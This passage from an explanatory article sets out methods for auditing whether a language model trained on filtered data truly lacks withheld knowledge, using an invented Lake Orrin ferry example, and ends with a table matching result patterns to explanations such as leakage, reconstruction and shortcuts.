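An untrained network is a weak control, because training also teaches a model general English. The 12-point gain might come from learning what sounds plausible, without any knowledge of Lake Orrin. A better control would be a model trained without the maps and boating rules. BioRiskEval addressed a similar problem by using Llama as a control for Evo 2. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. Yang suggests drawing on amnesic probing, which erases a feature from the activations. If the model's answers stay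 the same, it probably wasn't using that feature.

### Raising the effort

The last test is to try harder to draw out the knowledge. The auditor starts with plain questions, then adds worked examples, room to reason, repeated attempts, feedback and fine-tuning on the question format, recording the score at each step. If the never-exposed model stays at the floor while the twin improves, the knowledge is probably missing rather than just hard to draw out.

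Extra effort can also raise a score without uncovering any knowledge. A model that guesses blindly will get at least one right answer in ten attempts on 94 per cent of four-option questions, so the chance baseline has to rise with the number of attempts. Reporting the best result from several methods also inflates the score. On a 400-question test, the best of ten independent methods would score about 28 per cent by luck alone. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the method and reporting its score on the other half.

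O'Brien and colleagues ran into a related problem when they altered a filtered model's internal activations to make it answer 32 practice questions correctly. The same alteration worked surprisingly well on new multiple-choice questions but failed on the fill-in version. They suspect it taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

More of the same kind of effort may not help much. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, feedback from a stronger model raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 20.5 to 36.6 per cent, but the model still recovered only half of the algorithms. Starting over seemed more likely to produce a new idea than revising a failed attempt. An auditor should therefore vary the starting point as well as the amount of reasoning.

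The auditor also has to test the system people will use. Yakura and colleagues warn that information from after a cutoff can enter through prompts, search tools or safety components, even if the model itself contains none of it.

### Reading the results together

No single test separates all the explanations, but some combinations of results are fairly clear. In the ferry example, they might look like this:

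| Pattern of results | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The model names the oldest ferry, and a search finds the name in a hotel brochure | Leakage |
| It gives the minimum crossing time but no ferry names, and fails once the developer removes the maps and boating rules and retrains it | Reconstruction |
| It picks the right crossing time from four options but can't give one without them | Shortcut |
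| It can give the crossing time only when the prompt contains the lake's width and the speed limit | It can make the inference but doesn't combine the premises from memory |
| It plans trips well from a timetable in the prompt but knows no departure times | A skill learned from other timetables, without the withheld facts |
| A probe does equally well on the model and on an untrained network | The probe learned from its labels |
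| The model stays at the floor however hard the auditor tries, while the twin does well | The knowledge is probably absent, for questions of this kind |
| The model and its twin both stay at the floor | The test is too hard for these models and shows nothing about the filter |
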